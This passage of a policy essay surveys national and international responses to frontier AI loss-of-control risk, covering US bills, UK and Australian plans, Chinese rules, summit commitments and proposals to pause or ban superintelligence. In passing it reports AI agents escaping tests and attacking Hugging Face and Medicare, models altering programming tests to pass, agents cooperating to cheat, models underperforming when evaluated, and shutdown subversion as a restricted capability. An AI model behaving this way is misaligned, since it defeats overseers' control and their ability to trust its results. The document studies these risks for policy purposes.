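The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still pass general laws, protect children, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. They could probably also keep their whistleblower protections, which the bill does not address.

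The June draft was broader than the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of a model, including a California law on disclosing training data. It would have expired after three years, whereas the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date.

Supporters of a ceiling want companies to answer to one set of rules. Trahan argued in July for "a single, clear national standard", according to Rep. Obernolte's office, and technology groups complain about the cost of complying with several sets of rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's override of state laws a "generational mistake", because states have acted while Congress stalled. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made a similar objection in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation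 bill*.

The case for a floor is stronger because the FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, neither Commerce nor a state could bring those models under the rules on frameworks and audits until Congress amended the law.

The other is a gap in timing. The bill would override state rules as soon as it became law, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. Verification would take longer. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first one is licensed and available. For about 18 months, these companies could have neither a state auditor nor a federal verifier. One group that otherwise praised the bill asked its sponsors to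 leave state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready, which would be a simple fix.

Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised version that would keep stronger state protections and override weaker ones, but she had not released the bill text by 26 November. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would reject any federal law that stops states from setting stricter rules, and he is drafting a bill on testing and audits with minimum requirements that states could exceed. In December 2025 he had been willing to let federal rules displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard".

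A federal floor, which would override only weaker state laws, offers companies very little. A company that meets the stricter federal law has to do almost nothing more to comply with a weaker state one, so it gains almost nothing when the state law is removed. Industry and the White House want uniform rules from Congress, and Democrats who refuse to agree to them lose their best bargaining chip. Obernolte, who wanted a national standard, may not keep supporting the bill as revised.

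In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The proposal included no federal safety rules in exchange, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would vote on a bill that did.

### Counting the votes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The Associated Press confirms that they are retaking Congress, but the seat counts are Wiblin's. He puts them at 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 House seats. A bill needs one of three majorities, depending on who opposes it.

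| What the vote has to do | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if no Democrat defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 250 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 250 | Up to 40 |

These figures assume that every member votes, since an override takes two thirds of those present. Supporters should be able to find four Republican senators. Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have both pushed for action on AI, and the FRONTIER Act has 11 House co-sponsors from both parties. Overriding a veto would require a quarter of all Republican senators and more than a fifth of House Republicans to vote against a president of their own party. Each Democrat who defects would have to be replaced by one more Republican.

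Trump's position on a given bill is therefore decisive, and he has not ruled out all legislation. He asked Congress for a federal law that overrides state ones, and his Accord leaves room for later regulation. He would probably find it easiest to sign a bill that makes the Accord's audits compulsory, limits how strict state rules can be, and contains no power to stop a model. Many Democrats would vote against that. They would prefer a bill that sets a federal minimum states can exceed and includes a strong power to stop models, but Trump would probably veto it.

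Congress can also attach a measure to a bill that a president is reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Supporters of overriding state laws tried this in late 2025 and failed. Wiblin suggests using this tactic to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also thinks incident reports, whistleblower protection and kill switches might win the support of two thirds of both chambers, though he is less sure of these than of tighter controls on chip exports to China. Committees need only a majority, and not the president's consent, to question AI executives under oath.

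Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Republican leaders control what reaches the floor until January, and Trump could block a bill that reached him in the last days of the session by not signing it, and Congress could not override him. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January would have to be reintroduced under a new number. Lieu would be well placed to reintroduce his, because House Democrats elected him on 18 November to chair their caucus, their fourth most senior post.

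## How have other governments responded, alone and together?

Most companies that build frontier models are in the United States or China, so other governments have to deal with systems built and tested abroad. The United Kingdom and Australia have promised to act on loss of control but have not passed any law on it. China vets AI services before the public can use them, though mainly for political content. Governments have also made joint promises since 2023, none of which gives anyone the right to inspect a model.

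### An institute that works by invitation

Britain's main contribution is the AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, which tests advanced models and researches ways to make them safer. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls it the world's largest government team doing this work. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

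When a developer agrees to a test, the institute usually gets access to the model shortly before release. Its staff give the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and try to bypass its safeguards. They tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to change and when to release the model. The institute can publish its findings but can't delay the release.

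Ministers created the institute without an act of Parliament, so it has no legal right to see a model. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. That approach works for a hiring tool but not for an agent that escapes during testing, before anyone has put it to use. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that regulators also lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones.

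The arrangement proved fragile that month. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September after declining to submit it to the institute, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had been given access. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. But the institute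 had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of the month, so the policy was either new or inconsistently applied.

By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

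Relying on goodwill has other drawbacks. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face breach. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing a public research agency while lobbying for Anthropic.

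A legal right of access would help, but only up to a point. If British law required a test before release and the White House forbade the test, Anthropic would probably keep the model out of Britain, since otherwise it would have to disobey one of the two governments.

### Ten gaps and a proposed bill

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, is the fullest official account of what Britain lacks. The MPs on the committee found ten gaps:

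- ministers have not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable;
- no public body has a legal right of access to models;
- nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims;
- controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models are too weak;
- developers need not produce evidence of safety before a release;
- they need not report incidents;
- no official has the power to restrict or halt an unsafe model;
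- safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models;
- people harmed by AI lack adequate routes to redress;
- whistleblowers lack adequate protection.

Suppose an agent escapes from a test at a laboratory in London and breaks into a charity's servers. The charity might have to report a data breach, but no AI law would require the laboratory to tell ministers that it had lost control of its agent. The institute could ask to examine the agent, but the laboratory could refuse. The police could investigate the break-in, but no AI regulator could forbid the laboratory from restarting the test the next morning.

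The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the bill would create a regulator that could demand independent checks, pause risky training and testing, prohibit a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

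The committee would keep the regulator separate from the institute. An opinion piece from a year earlier, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), proposed making the institute itself the regulator. Separation may help because companies may be more open with testers who cannot fine them. But few people know how to test a frontier model, and two public bodies would compete to hire them. Separation seems right as long as the institute depends on companies inviting it to test their models. Their goodwill would matter less if the new regulator could compel access.

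The MPs acknowledged that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. Their regulator could halt a training run in London, but for a model trained in California it could probably only stop the company from serving British users. Even that would be hard with a Chinese open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### What ministers have done so far

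The UK Parliament has not legislated on loss of control, although ministers have taken the idea seriously for some time. In a letter about the institute, Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Narayan made much the same point in a written answer in March 2026.

The Cabinet Office published the first specific plans on 12 October in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government said it would consider loss of control as part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. It would also look at how companies could report near misses, and it would plan for AI agent incidents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. It promised to support AI verification, a new field that checks developers'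 claims about how they built and tested a system.

Most of these measures were promises to examine something. The furthest along was a scheme that uses AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems, and two pilots had helped to fix over 1,000 of them. The scheme makes a break-in harder for a criminal or a runaway agent, but it places no duty on developers. Narayan asked developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that he also called a major attack like the one on Medicare "likely, if not inevitable".

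A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for ministers to find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Both could be right, because a clause with a modest purpose can still let ministers write far-reaching rules later. If Smith is right, the clause would partly close the committee's second gap.

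Backbenchers and peers have tried to get more from the bill:

| Who proposed it | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Alex Sobel, Labour MP, with 11 supporters | Let a minister shut down AI systems or data centres that pose a catastrophic risk; make data centres rehearse for it |
| Lord Clement-Jones, Liberal Democrat peer | Give ministers emergency powers of a similar kind |
| Lord Tarassenko, peer | Give the AI Security Institute statutory powers |

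The government did not endorse Sobel's proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Under it, data-centre operators could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. Mark Boost, who runs a British cloud company, supported the peers' version but said it solved only half the problem because Britain relies heavily on foreign technology, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Boost has an interest in saying this because he competes with the foreign companies, but a British minister can't switch off a data centre in Virginia. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links Tarassenko's three amendments to the Hugging Face breach.

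The bill had still not become law at the start of December. It would require providers of essential services, data centres and IT companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, the victim would have to report the attack but might not know whose agent had carried it out. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* also mentions a separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, but it is a private member's bill, and these seldom pass without government help.

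### Burnham's warning

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without people, had "come a lot closer in recent months". The institute warned that, on the current course, AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

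The institute called itself "highly uncertain" about that forecast. It was more confident that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The claim about safety techniques is the better basis for policy because it doesn't depend on predicting how fast AI will improve.

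Burnham also described a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. He said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Investigators had not established who was responsible. If people directed the attack, it was misuse, and it is weak evidence about whether AI systems will escape control. Misuse and loss of control call for some of the same defences, but a prime minister who presents them together may produce a policy that addresses only hackers.

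10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the government's commitments: a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair; a review of every department's cyber defences; and another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government also promised to pass the cyber bill and to review whether it should cover government services. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He did not announce the AI safety bill that the committee had called for twelve days earlier.

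### Australia's plan

The six safety duties that Australia announced on 10 November are still only a plan, with no draft text, starting date or thresholds. Piper Alderman lists what companies would have to do:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
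- publish safety and security frameworks and keep to them;
- adapt as standards and rules change.

The planned regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical advice. *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (Lundie, 2025) reports that the government announced plans for the institute in late 2025, linked to international commitments it had made in Seoul. On 25 May 2026, Australia and the UK agreed to share information on frontier AI (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). The agreement did not alert Australia to the Medicare incident the following month, because institutes can share only what developers have told them or what their own tests have found.

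The Rapid Review of that incident, led by the prime minister's department, made 18 recommendations. One was that the government consider requiring developers to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents within a fixed time. The review also asked it to consider changing the criminal law to cover serious misconduct. The government accepted the recommendations and said it had begun to carry them out, but its acceptance did not itself create a reporting duty.

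A duty to report misaligned behaviour would apply earlier than most existing laws, which take effect only after an injury or a breach. The threshold for reporting is hard to set, because developers routinely see models pursue unintended goals in training, usually in trivial ways such as passing a programming test by altering it. Requiring developers to report every case would give the regulator more reports than it could handle, while requiring reports only of cases that caused damage would add little to ordinary breach reporting. A workable rule might cover behaviour that gets past a safeguard the developer was relying on, whether or not it causes harm.

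The review also recommended exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents. Australia already limits how officials can use some of what the victims of cyberattacks tell them, so that a company can ask for help without giving the government evidence to use against it. But an AI developer may have caused the incident it reports, and broad protection could let it escape a penalty by confessing quickly. Without any protection, though, its lawyers will advise it to say as little as possible. A sensible compromise would restrict how the regulator can use the report itself but leave it free to use evidence from elsewhere.

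### What is binding in China

Chinese official documents describe loss of control more bluntly than British or Australian ones. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, published a year later under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It recommends that people keep the final say over AI systems and be able to intervene in their operation. It also grades risks by what a system is for, how capable it is and how widely people use it.

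The framework is guidance that companies can legally ignore. Such guidance can still matter because the same committee writes technical standards that Chinese regulators have used when deciding whether to let a chatbot launch.

China's main binding rules date from August 2023. A company offering generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion, as most chatbots could. Officials have mostly checked whether the model gives politically forbidden answers. The rules exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a laboratory testing an agent internally. Lawyers are arguing over a similar question in the European Union.

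China's Cybersecurity Law has also included an article on AI since January 2026. The article commits the state to better risk monitoring and safety supervision but gives developers no specific instructions about control. Rules on human-like chatbots took effect on 15 July, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026). They mainly concern people's relationships with chatbots.

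China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan. Scholars have published their own drafts, which have no legal force. One, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require a permit for AI on a "negative list" of risky uses. Another, which CSET translated in 2024, would put extra duties on "critical AI", including foundation models above a certain size.

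If AI agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the government could order the company to stop work with far fewer legal obstacles than a Western government would face. But China has no published rule requiring laboratories to look for this danger beforehand, and foreigners have no way to find out whether an incident has happened.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government published a discussion paper that listed loss of control as a risk alongside misuse and harm to society, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said loss of control was unlikely and nobody needed to lose sleep over it. He would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully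 understand", according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. Britain still has no such law three years later, although it understands AI much better.

The EU, the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU later used the same words in the preamble to its AI Act. The declaration committed governments to cooperate on identifying risks but placed no duty on companies. Its most lasting product is the *International AI Safety Report*. The countries at Bletchley asked for the report and Britain provided the secretariat, according to a letter to MPs from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology.

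At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, each promised to publish a safety framework that said which risks it considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model. This was an unusually strong promise, but each company chose its own limits, and no outside body had the job of checking them. About a dozen companies published frameworks over the next year, and California has since required large developers to publish one. In a separate statement at Seoul, which China did not sign, ministers named a model's ability to evade human oversight as a possible source of severe risk.

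The emphasis then moved to the benefits of AI. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and JD Vance, the US vice-president, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the text contained too little on national security. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes. Companies there made two useful promises, to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages, but neither limits what a company may build.

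Many countries have no frontier developers and worry more about being left out of the technology than about losing control of it, so governments had reasons for the change besides indifference to safety. Narayan, who had just returned from India, told a UK parliamentary committee that the central question there had been how to combine adoption with trust, security and safety. Even the network of national AI safety institutes has renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

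| Agreement | What governments or companies promised | Who can check | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | To cooperate on identifying risks, including loss of control | Nobody | An international scientific report; several countries have set up institutes |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | To publish frameworks and not build or release models with intolerable risks | The public, from what companies publish | About a dozen frameworks within a year |
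| Paris statement, 2025 | Inclusive, sustainable and safe AI, in general terms | Nobody | The US and UK did not sign |
| New Delhi company commitments, 2026 | To share data on AI use and test models in more languages | The public, from what companies publish | Too recent to judge |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | To talk, and to tell each other about AI incidents | Neither side | An announcement and a deadline for the next exchange |
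| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Human control, transparency, independent checks and public benefit | Undecided | Nothing agreed |

### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly every frontier developer. Their previous understanding, reached by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024, was only that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

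After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The difference in names may be trivial, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but it leaves unclear whether the talks are about today's agents or much more powerful future systems.

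The channel could be useful in an emergency. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. Washington could prevent that by calling to say that the agents had escaped and to explain how to recognise them. But the laboratory would first have to notice the escape and tell the US government. OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and no federal law then required the company to report the attack. China would also have to believe the explanation, even though a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing.

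### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, for 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November. The compact would set four guardrails. People should be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

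10 Downing Street describes the first guardrail as ensuring that "AI does what we want", which is alignment in everyday language. The leaders of the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia do not all want the same things, so they could more easily agree on the second half of the guardrail, about being able to notice trouble and intervene. The guardrails do not include the ban on superintelligence that some campaigners want in a treaty.

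The G20's membership is better suited to a compact on frontier AI than the earlier summits' signatories suggest, because it includes countries with leading developers and most of the large markets. But the G20 has no inspectors, its declarations are not treaties, and it normally works by consensus. Trump has said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. They could do the same in Manchester, but a compact without the United States would leave out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

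Technical work is the most likely to survive an American refusal. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. If several governments wrote the same standards into their own laws, companies would have to meet them to sell models in those countries, even without a compact.

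### Should national rules wait for an agreement?

People who think national rules are nearly useless point out that an agent can attack a country from anywhere. Even if Australia had had the world's strictest AI law in June, it could not have inspected the American company whose agent entered the Medicare portal. Strict rules could also drive developers abroad, costing the country jobs and making it harder for the government to see what the developers are doing. Trump's advisers make the same argument about China. Once anyone releases a dangerous downloadable model, every country is exposed to it.

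One argument for national laws is that an international agreement would need them to carry it out. A treaty binds governments, which must then bind the companies on their territory. If Britain promised other countries that no laboratory in London was running an uncontrolled agent, it would need a legal right to inspect those laboratories, which it does not have. A country with its own inspectors can also offer other countries something in return for access to their laboratories.

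National rules can reach foreign companies that want to sell their products. Australia's six duties would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate there, and the EU already uses access to its market in this way. But a developer that would hesitate to give up the EU's 450 million people might skip a smaller market like Australia, or release its models there late. Small countries could reduce that risk by adopting the EU's rules, since a company that already complied with them would have little reason to stay away.

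National action has also come before international agreement in the past. In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals worldwide, followed nine years later. National bans had pushed companies to look for substitutes and made a treaty look practical. AI is a harder case. Manufacturers could replace the propellant in a spray can fairly cheaply, but no one knows how to build an equally capable model that is certain to stay under control.

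How much an international agreement matters depends on what a rule is meant to achieve. Britain has no good reason to wait for one before introducing incident reports, whistleblower protection and inspections of local laboratories, which are worth having even if no other country adopts them. A limit on how fast developers may advance, or on what they may build, is much weaker if a rival country ignores it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee told ministers that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home, and Burnham himself said that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit.

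## Should the most advanced development be slowed, paused or banned?

Most AI safety rules, in force or proposed, let developers build what they like as long as they take precautions. Some people, including a few who run AI companies, think the precautions are falling behind development and want to limit its pace. The Trump administration opposes any such limit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants Congress to set one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a pause, followed by a permanent ban on superintelligence.

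### Full speed, with safety work alongside

The Trump administration argued in *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan of July 2025, that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's technical standards and gain economic and military advantages, and that AI would help people discover new drugs, materials and sources of energy. On this view, a slowdown delays the benefits and may hand the advantages to China. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI even after the Hugging Face breach, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).

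The plan acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommended federal research on understanding and controlling models. Researchers would do this work while developers kept building, and officials would test the models that companies volunteered.

Safety researchers need capable models to study, which is a good argument for developing advanced AI and researching how to control it at the same time. Nobody could have learned how hundreds of agents cooperate to cheat a test by studying the chatbots of 2022. But nothing in the plan links the two efforts, so no developer has to wait if research on control falls two years behind.

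### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that two developments had convinced him to call for a slowdown. Progress had accelerated since mid-year, partly because models were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He estimated that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

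Amodei proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company, as bank supervisors do in banks, with a desk, a badge and direct access to staff. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from what the evaluators published, but not findings it disliked. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so the US government would have to grant an exemption. Third, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, possibly over a limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared such a limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought it only just possible.

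The sequel, on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation, including risk assessment before training and a waiting period before a new frontier model may help to improve future ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic would start with 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's wait exempts safety work, and under his proposal a qualified agency could extend the legally required wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that quotes him at length.

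The wait limits how often one model can help build the next. Even if training took no time, this could happen at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, six times with a 60-day wait and four times with a 90-day wait. The limit stays the same however capable the models become, which is why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. Today's models can't build a successor alone, so for now the rule would mainly prevent capabilities researchers from using the newest model for a few months. That would still matter, because METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

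The wait between new models doesn't limit how much more capable each one can be, so four large jumps a year would be legal. A developer could also keep updating an old model and claim that it was not new.

### A pause, then a permanent ban

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Sanders answered people who want only a slowdown by saying that when a car is racing towards a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal".

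The bill would first pause the training of advanced AI systems. It generally defines these as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's permission to develop or distribute an advanced model. The department could order a dangerous system taken offline or made inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent from the start.

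People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

Several employees of AI companies support the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It is still unlikely to become law after Democrats take over in January, because Trump could veto it.

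### What the pause would reach

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. That is twice the bill's threshold. By June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, and there must be many more now. The pause would therefore stop work well behind the frontier.

By a rough calculation, a well-funded start-up can afford a training run that crosses the line of 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and typically achieves around 40% of that in training, or 4 × 10^14. The run would therefore take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the computing would cost about $14 million.

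A higher threshold would concentrate the pause on the leading developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier U.S. Senate bill, would have set the threshold for advanced systems at 10^26 operations, five times what GPT-4 needed. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. For language models, Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. A low threshold stays useful for longer, and the bill would have the department's secretary adjust it every year.

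The pause would leave ChatGPT and other released products available, but it would forbid developers from modifying or fine-tuning covered models. That could make existing models less safe. When researchers find a way around a model's safeguards, as Amazon's did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the developer may need to retrain the model to fix the problem. Under the pause, the developer would have to filter the model's answers with a separate system or withdraw the model. An exemption for safety fixes would help, but someone would have to check that the fixes did not also make the model more capable.

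The end of the pause would also be hard to predict. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau opened a year later and had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. A president or Senate that wanted to prolong the pause could leave the new department's posts unfilled. A fixed end date that Congress could extend would avoid this problem.

### How would an official recognise superintelligence?

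Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their 23 September press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a narrower test, requiring a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

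Neither version specifies which humans to compare the system with. Suppose a model is tested on 100 intellectual tasks, from translating a contract to proving a theorem, and beats the average adult on 80 of them but the best specialist on only 20. Its makers would have committed a serious crime if the comparison is with the average adult, because the model exceeds human performance in most domains, but the ban would not cover it if the comparison is with specialists. Under the September summary's wording, a prosecutor could argue that superintelligence already exists, since today's models match most people at a broad range of written work.

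The test about disempowering humanity is even harder to apply. An official could measure some of the relevant abilities, such as hacking, persuasion or self-copying to other machines, but there is no known formula for deciding from those scores whether a model meets the test. The answer also depends on where the model is used, since one that could do little harm in a sealed laboratory might do a great deal if it ran a country's power grid. A model may also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being evaluated.

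A developer also can't fully test a model until it is trained, and by then the developer may already have broken the ban. The sponsors' best answer is in another part of the bill, which restricts specific dangerous capabilities. These include subverting shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and developing new AI in place of humans. An official can check for the first by giving a model a task, ordering it to stop and seeing whether it does. OpenAI's agents demonstrated the second in July. Unlike the ban, which depends on a threshold nobody can yet identify, these restrictions could affect existing models.

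The vagueness would matter most in a criminal trial. To prove recklessness, prosecutors normally have to show that the defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it, and a developer could answer that experts disagreed about whether the model was anywhere near superintelligence. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Sanders and Casar could reply that the licensing rule avoids this problem, because a company that trained a model above 10^25 operations without permission would have broken the law whatever the model could do. That is a good reply, but it means that only the licensing part of the bill is enforceable.

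### What companies have already stopped

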